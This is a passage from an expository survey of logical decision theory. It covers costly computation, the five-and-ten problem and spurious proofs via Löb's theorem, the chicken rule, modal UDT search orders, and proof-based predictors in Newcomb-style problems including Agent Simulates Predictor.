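So far, the limit on computation has been imposed on the agent. If computation instead carries a penalty, the agent can also choose how much of it to do. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) traces this idea in game theory to Herbert Simon's 1955 work and credits Ariel Rubinstein's 1986 work with starting the study of players who are penalized for computation. In Rubinstein's model, a player chooses a simple machine to play the game, and a machine with more internal states carries a larger penalty.

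Halpern and Pass apply the same idea to a single decision maker, who chooses a program rather than an action. The decision maker's utility depends on the payoff and on a penalty, which can reflect the program's running time, memory use, size or even the difficulty of discovering it. It can then be rational for Savage's bettor not to compute the digit.

In the π problem, suppose the agent considers an even digit and an odd digit equally likely. Without computing the digit, it can expect 5 from either action. If it computes the digit first, it gets 10 half the time and 5 the other half, an average of 7.5. Computing is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the reward by less than 2.5. If it would reduce the reward by more, the agent is better off not computing, even though f(1) may be 10.

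The agent's probabilities matter just as much in the primality bet. With the original payoffs, answering is better than passing on average if the chance of being right exceeds 50.05%. Only about 4% of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ are prime, so if n is drawn at random from them, always answering "not prime" earns more than 900 dollars on average without any computation. An agent that maximises expected money would pass only if "prime" and "not prime" seemed almost exactly equally likely, as they might if an opponent picked the number.

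Halpern and Pass also calculate the value of a hint. In one example, a safe with a 40-digit binary combination contains a secret worth 1,000,000 dollars, and the decision maker has time to try 2²⁰ combinations. Trying that many of the 2⁴⁰ possible combinations gives about a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe, which is worth about 95 cents. If the decision maker learns the first 20 digits, only 2²⁰ combinations remain, so success is certain. The hint is worth almost 1,000,000 dollars, although it reveals nothing about the secret. A hint about where to look for a proof can be valuable for the same reason.

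These calculations need probabilities for statements the agent hasn't proved, and proof search doesn't supply those probabilities. Halpern and Pass allow the decision maker to consider "impossible" states, such as one in which 1,000,003 is not prime. They also let the decision maker be uncertain about how long a program will run and what it will output, although both are mathematically determined.

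Choosing a program can also take a long computation. Halpern and Pass leave that computation out of the basic model, so it matters whether the decision maker chooses before or after seeing n. A decision maker who chooses before seeing n needs a program that works well across many numbers, and there may be no fast one. If the choice comes after, the best program just prints the right answer. Their earlier paper, *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), notes that such a program does no computation. But the decision maker has to know whether n is prime to tell it apart from the equally fast program that prints the wrong answer.

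## Five dollars or ten: proofs that point to the wrong outcome

A limit on proof search can make an agent miss a good outcome, but other agents choose badly because they search for long enough. The usual example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If we name each action after its bill, then f(5) = 5 and f(10) = 10. The problem is provably extensional, and PA proves the whole mapping in a few lines.

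This is the 10-or-5 problem again, which modal UDT solved with a single query. Whether an agent solves it depends on how it uses the proofs it finds. The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes the mistake informally. An agent supposes that it takes the five, recalls that it always maximises money, infers that five must be the larger amount, and takes the five.

### The agent's rule and the Löb argument

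*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents the mistake as a program. The world U() returns whatever amount the agent A() takes. The agent works as follows.

1. Search for PA proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

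The rule looks cautious, since the agent takes the ten unless it has a proof that the five is better. But let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". Then:

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent finds the proof and takes 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because an "if … then" with a false first half is always true.
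5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. The reasoning so far uses only the code of the two programs, and PA can carry it out. PA therefore proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

The table of worlds gives the same result. At world 0 every search succeeds by default, so the agent takes 5 and gets 5. This makes P true at world 0, so at world 1 the agent again has a proof of P and takes 5. The same happens at every later world.

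*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* accurately reduces the agent's rule to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". If PA proves that the agent takes $5, it proves P, and if PA proves P, it also proves that the agent finds the proof and takes $5. The rule therefore amounts to A₅ ↔ □A₅, whose only solution is ⊤.

The argument assumes that the agent finds any proof that exists. If the search is long but limited, Critch's version of Löb's theorem, which accounts for limits on proof length, can replace that assumption. An agent that searches only briefly finds no proof and takes the ten dollars by default, so it gets five dollars more than the agent that searches longer.

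Several readers of *Decision Theory*, by abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), asked why the same argument doesn't show that the agent takes the ten. Demski answered that the agent's code treats the two bills differently. The agent takes the five if it finds a proof that favours the five, and takes the ten only if it finds no such proof. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, since that would prove that PA is consistent. If the code instead returned 10 on finding a proof and 5 by default, the argument would show that the agent takes the ten.

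### A valid proof and a bad choice

P is true and its proof contains no error. PA also proves "if the agent takes 10, it gets 10" directly from the code of U(). This doesn't conflict with PA's proof that taking 10 yields 0, because PA proves that the agent doesn't take 10.

The proof of "taking 10 yields 0" is a *spurious proof*, one that succeeds only because the agent doesn't take that action. The sentence is true of this agent but would be false of an agent that always takes 10, so it gives no information about f(10). The agent still uses it to compare the two bills. It therefore takes the five, which keeps the sentence true, and never sees what taking the ten would have yielded. Thinking for longer only leads it back to the same proof.

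A person who knows that she will take the ten can also have absurd beliefs about what would happen if she took the five. Demski and Garrabrant give the example "I'd have to be blind!" Such a belief does no harm, because she takes the ten anyway. Absurd beliefs about the five are also harmless for modal UDT in the 10-or-5 problem when it tries the better action first. The agent above is harmed by its absurd belief because that belief is about the ten.

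One commenter denied that anything had gone wrong, since nobody had programmed the agent to maximise money. It was programmed to return 5 if it found a certain kind of proof, and it did. Demski agreed that the agent follows its code, but said that people had seriously proposed agents like it, and that anyone unfamiliar with spurious proofs could write such an agent by accident. His reply seems right, because the complaint is about the agent's design.

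A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* blames the agent's design for using the "if" of logic in place of the "if" in "what would happen if", a substitution that, on this view, unsurprisingly fails sometimes. The fault then lies in what the agent tries to prove, rather than in what PA proves. This fits the fact that stronger axioms don't help this agent. It takes 5 at every world, so P holds at every world, and PA with any added axiom still proves P. In the consistency problem, by contrast, the agent lacked a proof of f(1), and adding one true axiom supplied it.

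### A proof searcher that returns only valid proofs

Slepnev showed that an agent can check every proof it acts on and still have its outcome determined by its proof searcher. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The proof searcher, a separate program Q, gives the agent a proof. If it is a valid proof that some action a yields u and that not taking a yields at most u, the agent takes a. Otherwise, the agent tackles the problem in some other way.

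Q looks for a proof of just one sentence, X: "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most 5". Suppose X has a proof. Then Q finds it, the agent checks it and takes action 1, and the payoff is 5. This makes both halves of X true, the second because the agent did take action 1. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X. Q returns the proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

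X has to describe the agent's behaviour on the proof that the agent receives. A proof can't contain a full copy of itself, so X refers to it as "the output of Q". Q contains X, again by quining.

Slepnev concludes that Dai's "mathematical intuition module" must do more than return valid arguments, because valid arguments can lead the agent to choose any action at all.

Q is malicious, but a harmless-looking searcher can have the same effect. Suppose U() runs a long computation before it returns 10. The proof that the other action is better has to cover that computation, so it becomes long. The spurious proof for action 1 doesn't have to cover it, so it stays about as short as before. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious one first. Slepnev adds that if the long computation ends in 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof leads the agent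 to the right action.

Searching for short proofs first works only on easy problems. Demski and Garrabrant note that with the plain five-and-ten code, an agent that acts on the first complete comparison it finds will take the ten dollars, because the non-spurious proofs are very short. But if someone rewrites U() to be harder to predict while provably giving the same results, the shortest proof can be spurious.

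### Playing chicken

Slepnev's agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* avoids spurious proofs with the chicken rule, which Nesov had formulated earlier: before it compares payoffs, it takes any action that its proof system S proves it won't take. (If some action has no provable payoff, the program is to "break down and cry".)

Two lemmas show that this agent takes only the big box in Newcomb's problem:

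- **Lemma 1.** S proves that action 1 yields 1,000,000 and that action 2 yields 1,000. Both follow from the code of U() without any knowledge of the agent.
- **Lemma 2.** S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it also proved that action 1 yields 42. An action can't yield both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove that the agent doesn't take action 1. The chicken rule would then make the agent take an action that S had proved it doesn't take, and S would have proved something false. A sound system can't do that.

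The agent therefore finds the two true payoffs and no others, and takes action 1. The same two lemmas hold for the five-and-ten problem, where the agent takes the ten dollars.

Slepnev first wrote that a spurious proof would make S inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that it would only make S unsound. The difference affects the agent's choice. If we add the false axiom □⊥ to PA, which leaves it consistent, and the agent checks action 1 before action 2, then what the agent can prove depends only on world 0. There, the chicken rule makes it take action 1. At every later world the system therefore proves that the agent doesn't take action 2, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 1,000 dollars in Newcomb's problem.

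The lemmas also rely on the halting oracle, which finds every consequence of the axioms, while an ordinary theorem prover doesn't. Garrabrant gives the example of a prover that derives "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" but never "I take 5" by itself. The chicken rule doesn't apply to the longer sentence, but the Löb argument can still use it.

The rule also does not supply a missing proof. In the consistency problem, Slepnev's agent either gets the worse outcome or cannot prove any payoff for action 1, depending on how it breaks ties.

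### Best outcome first

Modal UDT has no chicken rule, but its search order serves much the same purpose. If PA proves that the agent avoids an action, it also proves that taking the action implies every outcome on the list, including the best. Modal UDT starts its search with the best outcome, so it finds that implication first, whereas an agent that started with bad outcomes would first find that the action implies a bad one.

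Soares and Fallenstein use this to show that the agent is safe when it reasons about itself. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take action a. Then "a leads to the best outcome" is provable, so the search stops during its first round. It can't stop at a, because the agent would then take a and PA would have proved something false. It must stop at another action that provably leads to the best outcome, and the agent gets that outcome. If PA doesn't rule out any action, none of the proofs is spurious. Soares and Fallenstein attribute the result to PA's consistency, but it needs soundness, as Slepnev's lemma does.

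The same procedure can fail when it evaluates another program. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the procedure evaluates a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program doesn't return Med, so it also proves "if it returns Med, the outcome is 3". If the procedure tries Med before High, it names Med as the program's best action. Nothing makes the program return Med, so the false recommendation never leads to a contradiction. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask whether such a program, or a rock with "Low" written on it, counts as an agent.

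### What the search order decides

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) determines exactly which search orders are safe. Its agent has a halting oracle and a list of possible payoffs for each action. The agent goes down each list, stores the first payoff it can prove for that action, and takes the action with the highest stored payoff, choosing the later action if there is a tie. PA proves the true payoff of every action, so each search succeeds.

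For this agent, the Löb argument also requires PA to prove that the agent will find "taking 10 yields 0" before "taking 10 yields 10". PA can prove this only if it can prove what order the agent searches in. Without this requirement, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

Benson-Tilsen first shows that the agent stores either the true payoff of an action or the first payoff on that action's list. If it stored anything else, PA would have proved two different payoffs for the action, and hence that the agent doesn't take it. But then every payoff would be provable, and the search would have stopped at the first. So the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the first entry in each list. In the five-and-ten problem, with the ten as the later action, the results are:

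| First payoff tried for the ten | First payoff tried for the five | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 or 10 | five |
| 0 | 0 | ten |
| 5 or 10 | any | ten |

Ignoring ties, a worse action beats a better one exactly when its true payoff and its first-tried payoff are both higher than the better action's first-tried payoff. In the top row, the five has a true payoff of 5 and a first-tried payoff of at least 5, and both are higher than the ten's first-tried payoff of 0. With more than two actions, these pairwise comparisons never form a cycle, so one action beats all the others, and the agent takes it.

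The designer doesn't know the true payoffs in advance, so the order has to work whatever they are. Benson-Tilsen concludes that the only such order starts every list with the highest possible payoff, or with a made-up payoff higher than any real one. An action that PA rules out then gets the top score, and the agent takes it, which is the chicken rule in another form. His proof assumes that payoffs can be arbitrarily large. There are small exceptions when the list is short. For example, with two actions and only 0, 5 and 10 as payoffs, the agent also always does well if the list for the action that wins ties starts with 5 and the other list starts with 10.

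### Objections to the chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen proved that agents of this kind need something like the chicken rule, but he did not like the rule because it makes the agent deliberately prevent its own proof system from predicting what it will do. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its source code would keep the rule.

The rule is hard to carry over to agents that use probabilities. Such an agent evaluates an action by calculating how likely each outcome is given that it takes the action. If it is certain that it won't take the action, the calculation gives 0/0. Benson-Tilsen notes that the obvious remedy, taking any action that has probability 0, may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences.

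Giving the untaken action a small positive probability avoids division by zero but doesn't make the agent's estimate of its outcome sensible. In an example Demski and Garrabrant use, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because a damaged agent would do other harmful things as well. If it goes left for that reason, it has made the five-and-ten mistake without proving anything. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a related failure in a system that sets probabilities through a market, where bets about the untaken action never lose money. One attempted remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random.

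### When the rule itself misleads

The cosmic ray has a counterpart in pure logic. The chicken rule ensures that PA can't rule out any action, so each action occurs at some world in the table. But an action that the agent doesn't really take may occur *only* at worlds where the rule applies, that is, where "PA proves that the agent doesn't take this action" is true. Fallenstein built a variant of the five-and-ten problem that punishes the agent at exactly those worlds. It has two actions and three outcomes:

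- U_best ↔ A₁ ∧ ¬□¬A₁
- U_middle ↔ A₂
- U_worst ↔ A₁ ∧ □¬A₁

Action 2 always gets the middle outcome. Action 1 gets the best outcome unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it gets the worst. Since PA is sound, it never proves this about an agent that takes action 1. Every such agent gets the best outcome, so f(1) = best and f(2) = middle.

Modal UDT with PA, trying action 1 first, behaves as follows.

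| World | □¬A₁ | Implication acted on | Action taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | 1 → best | 1 | worst |
| 1 | false | 2 → best | 2 | middle |
| 2 and later | false | 2 → middle | 2 | middle |

In reality the agent takes action 2 and gets the middle outcome. It takes action 1 only at world 0, where action 1 gets the worst outcome. PA therefore proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets the worst outcome". Trying action 2 first doesn't help, because the agent then takes action 1 only at world 1, where □¬A₁ is again true.

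Fallenstein had announced this example in *Third-person counterfactuals*. The test in that post assigns the worst outcome to action 1 and the middle one to action 2. PA rules out neither action, so the pair is fully informative and action 2 counts as optimal. Fallenstein considers this a fault in the test, and the table supports that view. From world 1 on, □¬A₁ is false, so the condition for the worst outcome already fails in reality. The test doesn't reflect this because its only evidence about action 1 comes from world 0.

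This problem combines two failures that occurred separately in the earlier ones. PA cannot prove that f(1) = best, since "an agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome" is equivalent to the consistency of PA. For the agent in question, PA also has a proof that gives the wrong outcome for action 1. Modal UDT had only the first failure in the consistency problem, because it acted on "action 2 → worse", which agrees with f. The five-and-ten agent had only the second.

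### Whether a stronger system repairs the variant

Fallenstein says at one point that modal UDT also fails on this problem with stronger proof systems, but later says that the argument covers only PA. We can use the table to settle which is right. This version adds the axiom ¬□⊥ to the agent's system, while the box in the problem still means provability in PA.

| World | Action 1 first: action | Outcome | Action 2 first: action | Outcome |
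|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | worst | 2 | middle |
| 1 | 1 | best | 2 | middle |
| 2 | 1 | best | 1 | worst |
| 3 and later | 1 | best | 2 | middle |

The stronger agent takes action 1 and gets the best outcome if action 1 comes first, as in Fallenstein's order. If action 2 comes first, the agent still takes action 2.

For any agent, action 1 brings the worst outcome at the first world where the agent takes it, because the agent has avoided action 1 at every earlier world and □¬A₁ is therefore true. At every later world, action 1 brings the best outcome. The agent needs an axiom that excludes that first world. If it tries action 1 first, that world is world 0, and ¬□⊥ excludes it. If it tries action 2 first, no axiom of the form ¬□ⁿ⊥ works, however large n is, because the agent takes action 2 at every world up to n and first takes action 1 at world n + 1, which the axiom does not exclude.

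For provably extensional problems, a large enough n always worked. Fallenstein suspected that this problem isn't provably extensional, and the suspicion is correct because two agents can both take action 1 in world 1 and get different outcomes. An agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome there, while one that takes action 1 if and only if PA is consistent gets the worst.

A true axiom can still help the agent that tries action 2 first. One such axiom is □□⊥ → □⊥, which is false only at world 1, where this agent first takes action 1. With this axiom added to PA, the agent takes action 1 from world 1 on and gets the best outcome in reality. The axiom ¬□□⊥ gives a stronger system, since it implies □□⊥ → □⊥, but with it the agent goes back to action 2. The designer who adds □□⊥ → □⊥ also has to know the order in which the agent tries the actions, because the agent that tries action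 1 first takes action 2 with that axiom, just as it does with PA alone.

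## Predictors that work by proof

In Fallenstein's variant of the five-and-ten problem, the outcome of action 1 depends on whether PA proves that the agent avoids action 1. PA never proves this of an agent that takes action 1, so all such agents get the same outcome. But in a problem where only agents that *provably* take action 1 get a reward, two agents can both take action 1 and only one of them get the reward. The action then doesn't determine the outcome, so f(1) doesn't exist.

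The optimality theorem doesn't apply to such problems, because it guarantees the best outcome in the mapping f, and they have no f. Its proof also fails, because it requires PA to prove that agents taking the same action get the same outcome.

One can still compare an agent's result on a given problem with the best result any decision theory gets on it. But there are two very simple problems for which no single theory can match the best result on both.

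### Two problems that no modal theory wins together

Patrick LaVictoire found the two problems while working with Marcello Herreshoff. Each has two actions, a better outcome and a worse one:

- P₁ gives the better outcome exactly if PA proves that the agent takes action 1.
- P₂ gives the better outcome exactly if PA proves that the agent takes action 2.

The agent that always takes action 1 wins P₁, and the agent that always takes action 2 wins P₂, because PA proves what both of them do. But no decision theory T can win both problems if T is a list of formulas in which the outcomes appear only inside boxes, the kind covered by the theorem about evil problems.

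1. If PA is inconsistent, every boxed formula is true. Every part of T's formulas that refers to the problem is inside a box, so T takes the same action in P₁ and P₂. PA can prove this lemma.
2. PA therefore proves that if T takes action 1 in P₁ and action 2 in P₂, then PA is consistent.
3. Suppose T wins both problems. Then PA proves that T takes action 1 in P₁ and action 2 in P₂.
4. By steps 2 and 3, PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA would then be inconsistent, which it isn't.

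The lemma is about world 0 in the table of worlds, where T takes the same action in both problems. Anything PA proves also holds at world 0, so PA cannot prove that T takes the other action.

Modal UDT with PA, trying action 1 first, wins P₁ because it takes action 1 at every world. On P₂ it does this:

| World | □(1 → better) | □(2 → better) | □(1 → worse) | □(2 → worse) | Action taken | Outcome |
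|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | 1 | better |
| 1 | true | true | false | true | 1 | worse |
| 2 | false | true | false | true | 2 | worse |
| 3 and later | false | false | false | true | 2 | worse |

In reality, modal UDT takes action 2, which P₂ is meant to reward, but gets the worse outcome. PA can't prove that modal UDT takes action 2, because modal UDT takes action 1 at worlds 0 and 1.

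Adding a consistency axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ to the agent's system doesn't help for any n, although a large enough n is sufficient on extensional problems. If PA is inconsistent, so is every stronger system, and the agent still takes action 1 at world 0.

The impossibility depends on T learning about its problem only by checking what is provable about the outcomes. An agent can win both problems by reading the problem's text and taking action 1 if it is P₁ and action 2 if it is P₂. The result of comparing two texts is easy to prove in PA. Such an agent is useless on a problem its designer didn't foresee, but it shows that P₁ and P₂ themselves don't rule out winning both.

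### Giving the predictor more axioms

The proof used PA's inability to prove its own consistency, so a predictor with stronger axioms might behave differently. PA+n is PA with the added axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥. A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* asked what happens if the predictor in both problems searches for proofs in PA+100. Step 4 no longer leads to a contradiction, because PA+100 proves that PA is consistent. The commenter concluded that an agent can then win both problems by doing one thing if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails.

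Step 4 fails, but a stronger lemma repairs the proof. Suppose PA+100 is inconsistent. Then it proves everything, so both problems give the better outcome. PA can also prove that they do, because it can check a contradiction in PA+100. T's choice depends only on what is provable about the problems' outcomes, which is the same for both, so T takes the same action in both. Therefore, if PA+100 proved that T takes action 1 in P₁ and action 2 in P₂, it would prove its own consistency. So T still can't win both, and the same argument works for any number in place of 100.

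The commenter's idea works if the two problems pay recognisably different rewards. Let P₁ pay 10 or 0 and P₂ pay 11 or 0, and let the predictor use PA+1. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that the payoff is not 11, and otherwise takes action 2. In P₁ the payoff is never 11, so the agent takes action 1 at every world. In P₂ every box is true at world 0, so the agent takes action 1 there and gets 11. "The payoff is not 11" is therefore false at world 0, so the agent takes action 2 from world 1 on. PA+1 rules out world 0, so it proves that the agent takes action 2 in P₂.

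The commenter also suggested that, with N actions and one such problem for each, some theory should win them all exactly when the predictor has at least PA+(N − 1). This rule doesn't seem right for either version. If the rewards are identical, no predictor in the series is strong enough, and if they are all different, PA+1 is enough for any N.

### A predictor far ahead of the agent

The post itself is about a different hope. Perhaps a predictor can always foresee what an agent does if its axioms are far stronger than the agent's. The agent is the escalating version of modal UDT, whose first search uses PA+1, its second PA+2, and so on. LaVictoire had conjectured two things about simple problems in which the payoff depends on the agent's action and on what a much stronger system, such as PA+100, proves about that action:

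- The predictor is right, meaning that PA+100 proves whichever action the agent takes.
- The agent takes the action that is best on the assumption that the predictor is right.

Both are false. This problem refutes the claim about the predictor:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if (PA+100 proves "A() == 2") else 0
    else:
        return 5
```

The agent first looks for a proof in PA+1 that action 1 yields 10. If it found one, it would take action 1 and get 10, so PA+100 would have proved a falsehood. This search therefore fails. The searches for proofs that action 2 yields 10 and that action 1 yields 5 also fail, since neither outcome ever happens. The fourth search finds a proof that action 2 yields 5, and the agent takes action 2.

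PA+100 doesn't prove that the agent takes action 2. At every world up to 100, "PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2" is true by default, so action 1 pays 10 there. The agent's first search therefore succeeds at every world up to 101, and the agent takes action 1 there. PA+100 rules out only worlds 0 to 99, so worlds 100 and 101 are counterexamples to "the agent takes action 2". PA+102 would have made the right prediction. But if the problem refers to PA+102 instead, the agent takes action 1 up to world 103, and the predictor fails again.

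Exchanging the 10 and the 0 refutes the claim about the agent:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 0 if (PA+100 proves "A() == 2") else 10
    else:
        return 5
```

An agent that takes action 1 gets 10, since PA+100 is sound and won't prove that the agent takes action 2. To prove in its first search that taking action 1 gets it 10, the escalating agent would have to prove that PA+100 is consistent, which PA+1 can't do. The next two searches also fail, and the agent takes action 2, which PA+100 predicts correctly this time. It gets 5, half as much as an agent that always takes action 1.

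Unlike P₁ and P₂, both of these problems have a true outcome mapping, because a sound predictor never wrongly proves "the agent takes action 2". In the version with the 10 and the 0 exchanged, f(1) = 10 and f(2) = 5, and the agent fails because it can't prove that action 1 yields 10. Stronger axioms help here, because an agent that starts with PA+101 can prove this and takes action 1. The escalating agent would reach PA+101 only after a hundred failed searches, but it takes action 2, for an outcome of 5, long before that.

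For a predictor that is always right, the post suggests PA+Π₁. This theory adds to PA, as an axiom, every true statement of the form "all numbers have property X", where a computer can check X for any given number. The consistency of PA is one such statement, because it means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. No program can list all these axioms, so besides the extra axioms, the predictor has gained a kind of computing power that no computer has.

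### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs

In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor ran the agent, and modal UDT took only the big box and got 1,000,000. Suppose the predictor instead fills the big box if and only if PA proves that the agent takes only that box. Action 1 is still taking only the big box, and the agent considers it first.

| World | Implication acted on | Action taken | Big box | Payoff |
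|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 → 1,001,000 | 1 | full | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2 → 1,001,000 | 2 | full | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | 2 → 1,001,000 | 2 | empty | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 → 1,000,000 | 1 | empty | 0 |
| 4 and later | none | default | empty | 1,000 if the default is action 2, otherwise 0 |

The big box is empty in reality whatever the default action, because the agent takes both boxes at worlds 1 and 2. With action 1 as the default, the agent takes only the big box and gets nothing. Consistency axioms don't help either, because an agent with the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ takes both boxes at world n + 1. An agent that always takes only the big box gets 1,000,000.

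If modal UDT searches only proofs of at most L characters, with L reasonably large, it becomes an ordinary program that always finishes, so PA can prove what it does by tracing the run. PA also has a short proof that if any such program returns 1, then PA proves that it returns 1. It follows that taking only the big box yields 1,000,000. The agent finds no proof that either action yields 1,001,000, because it would act on such a proof and the conclusion would turn out false. So it takes only the big box, PA proves that it does, and the box is full. The same agent also wins both P₁ and P₂.

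The unlimited agent can find every proof that the limited agent can find, and many more, but it gets at most 1,000 while the limited agent gets 1,000,000. On an extensional problem, stronger true axioms eventually let the agent prove which outcome is best, and having them available does no harm. In this problem, the agent loses almost the whole prize by having the halting oracle, because PA can no longer prove what the agent will do.

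*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a similar proof for a predictor that searches through all PA proofs and stops at the first one that settles the agent's choice. The agent searches for proofs up to a length limit in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so the agent can prove that the predictor won't make a mistake. The agent takes only the big box and finds it full.

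### Agent Simulates Predictor

Gary Drescher described the opposite arrangement, called "Agent Simulates Predictor", in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor in full, but the predictor can't run the agent. Instead, it reasons from the agent's decision theory, which it knows, and a rough idea of how much the agent can compute. cousin_it's version appears at the top of LessWrong's page of posts on the problem.

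In Drescher's argument, the agent runs the predictor and learns what is in the big box. It then treats the contents as fixed, and since taking both boxes brings 1,000 more than taking one whatever the big box holds, it takes both. The predictor can work out, without running anything, that an agent of this type will learn the prediction and then take both boxes, so it leaves the big box empty. The agent gets 1,000, while a less capable agent might have got 1,000,000.

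*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* turns the argument into a proof by swapping the two systems. The predictor now searches ZFC proofs up to length N. It fills the big box if it finds a proof that the agent takes only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent is modal UDT, using PA with no limit on proof length.

1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can trace it step by step. PA therefore proves what is in the big box.
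2. If the box is full, PA proves "if I take both, I get 1,001,000". The agent finds this proof while it is still looking for the highest amount, and takes both.
3. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both yields 1,000 and taking only the big box yields 0. It proves no higher amount for either action, because the agent would act on such a proof and make it false. So the agent takes both.
4. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it can follow steps 1 to 3 without knowing what is in the box. The proof is short, and the predictor finds it.
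5. The predictor leaves the big box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000.

In step 1, PA proves what the predictor does, but not that the predictor is right. PA can't prove the soundness of ZFC, so for all the agent can prove, the box might be full even if it takes both. The limited agent that used ZFC, by contrast, could prove that the prediction would match its action, but couldn't work out the prediction beforehand.

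Giving the agent both an unlimited search and axioms strong enough to prove that ZFC is sound doesn't help. If the predictor found a proof that the agent takes both boxes, the agent would trace the search, trust the result and conclude that it won't take the big box alone. It would then have a spurious proof that taking the big box alone yields 1,001,000, and would take the big box alone, so the predictor's conclusion would be false. If the predictor found a proof that the agent takes only the big box, the agent would know that the box was full and would take both, so that conclusion would be false too. ZFC proves neither false statement, so the predictor finds no proof and leaves the box empty. The agent traces this search too and takes both boxes.

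| Agent | Predictor | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, limited proofs | PA, no limit | big box only | 1,000,000 |
| PA, no limit | ZFC, limited proofs | both | 1,000 |
| Stronger than ZFC, no limit | ZFC, limited proofs | both | 1,000 |

These results don't depend on comparing a finite search with an infinite one. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, reproduces the first two rows by giving one side ZFC and an ordinary halting oracle, and the other PA+Π₁ and a more powerful oracle. Whichever side has ZFC can prove that the other's conclusions about the relevant programs are correct, and whichever side has PA+Π₁ can find out what the other does.

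### Should the agent have looked?

A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* suggested that one could argue the agent is right to take both boxes, because its system doesn't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. But the commenter was still worried that PA proves that taking only the big box yields 0 and doesn't prove that it yields 1,000,000. If the proof of 0 were merely spurious, one would expect to find both proofs. The worry seems justified, since a program that always takes only the big box gets 1,000,000 from the same predictor.

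A more constructive response is to let the agent decide before it has worked out the prediction. If it finds a short proof that taking only the big box leads to 1,000,000, and acts on it at once, the predictor may be able to follow the whole process. The agent then has to know how short to keep its search, even though it could search for much longer. A fixed limit is easy to program but brings back the failures of limited search.

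An agent running modal UDT cannot choose the limit itself. It may well be able to prove that any decision it reaches by a long proof will earn only 1,000, but it acts on the first suitable proof it finds and has no step for setting a proof aside because of how long the search took. To choose the limit, an agent would have to treat running time as part of its choice, alongside the action.

Slepnev's follow-up to this idea uses a simpler predictor, which runs the agent for N steps and assumes that it takes both boxes if it hasn't finished by then. If both programs can call a halting oracle, the agent finishes almost immediately, because the oracle does the hard work in a single step. The predictor sees it take only the big box, and it gets 1,000,000. Without the oracle, the result depends on how N is written:

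- If N has no description much shorter than its own digits, the text of the problem has to contain about log N digits. Every proof about the problem has to quote that text. An agent that checks all texts in order of length will need more than N steps to reach such a proof, and by then the predictor has given up on it.
- If N is enormous but has a short description, for example as a tower of three exponents, the proof can be short too. An agent that keeps track of its own running time can find the proof well within N steps, prove that it is on time, and take only the big box.

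An agent that always takes only the big box succeeds in both cases, since it finishes in one step. An agent that has to work out from the text of the problem that it should take only the big box faces an obstacle.

One can also reject the problem as unfair. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* asks whether we should expect a good decision theory to do well when the outcome depends on the agent's algorithm as well as its action. The problem is unfair by the definition used for the optimality theorem, because an agent that takes only the big box gets 1,000,000 if the predictor can follow its reasoning and nothing if it can't. This is still very different from rewarding whichever program picks the alphabetically first option, since the predictor is trying to foresee an action and sometimes lacks the means. A commenter on the post instead counts a problem as fair if it captures some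 aspect of a real-world problem, and believes that Drescher distilled Agent Simulates Predictor from a problem about bargaining.

### When the predictor is another player

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Soares and Fallenstein's account of a bargaining game devised by Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, and otherwise both receive nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely.

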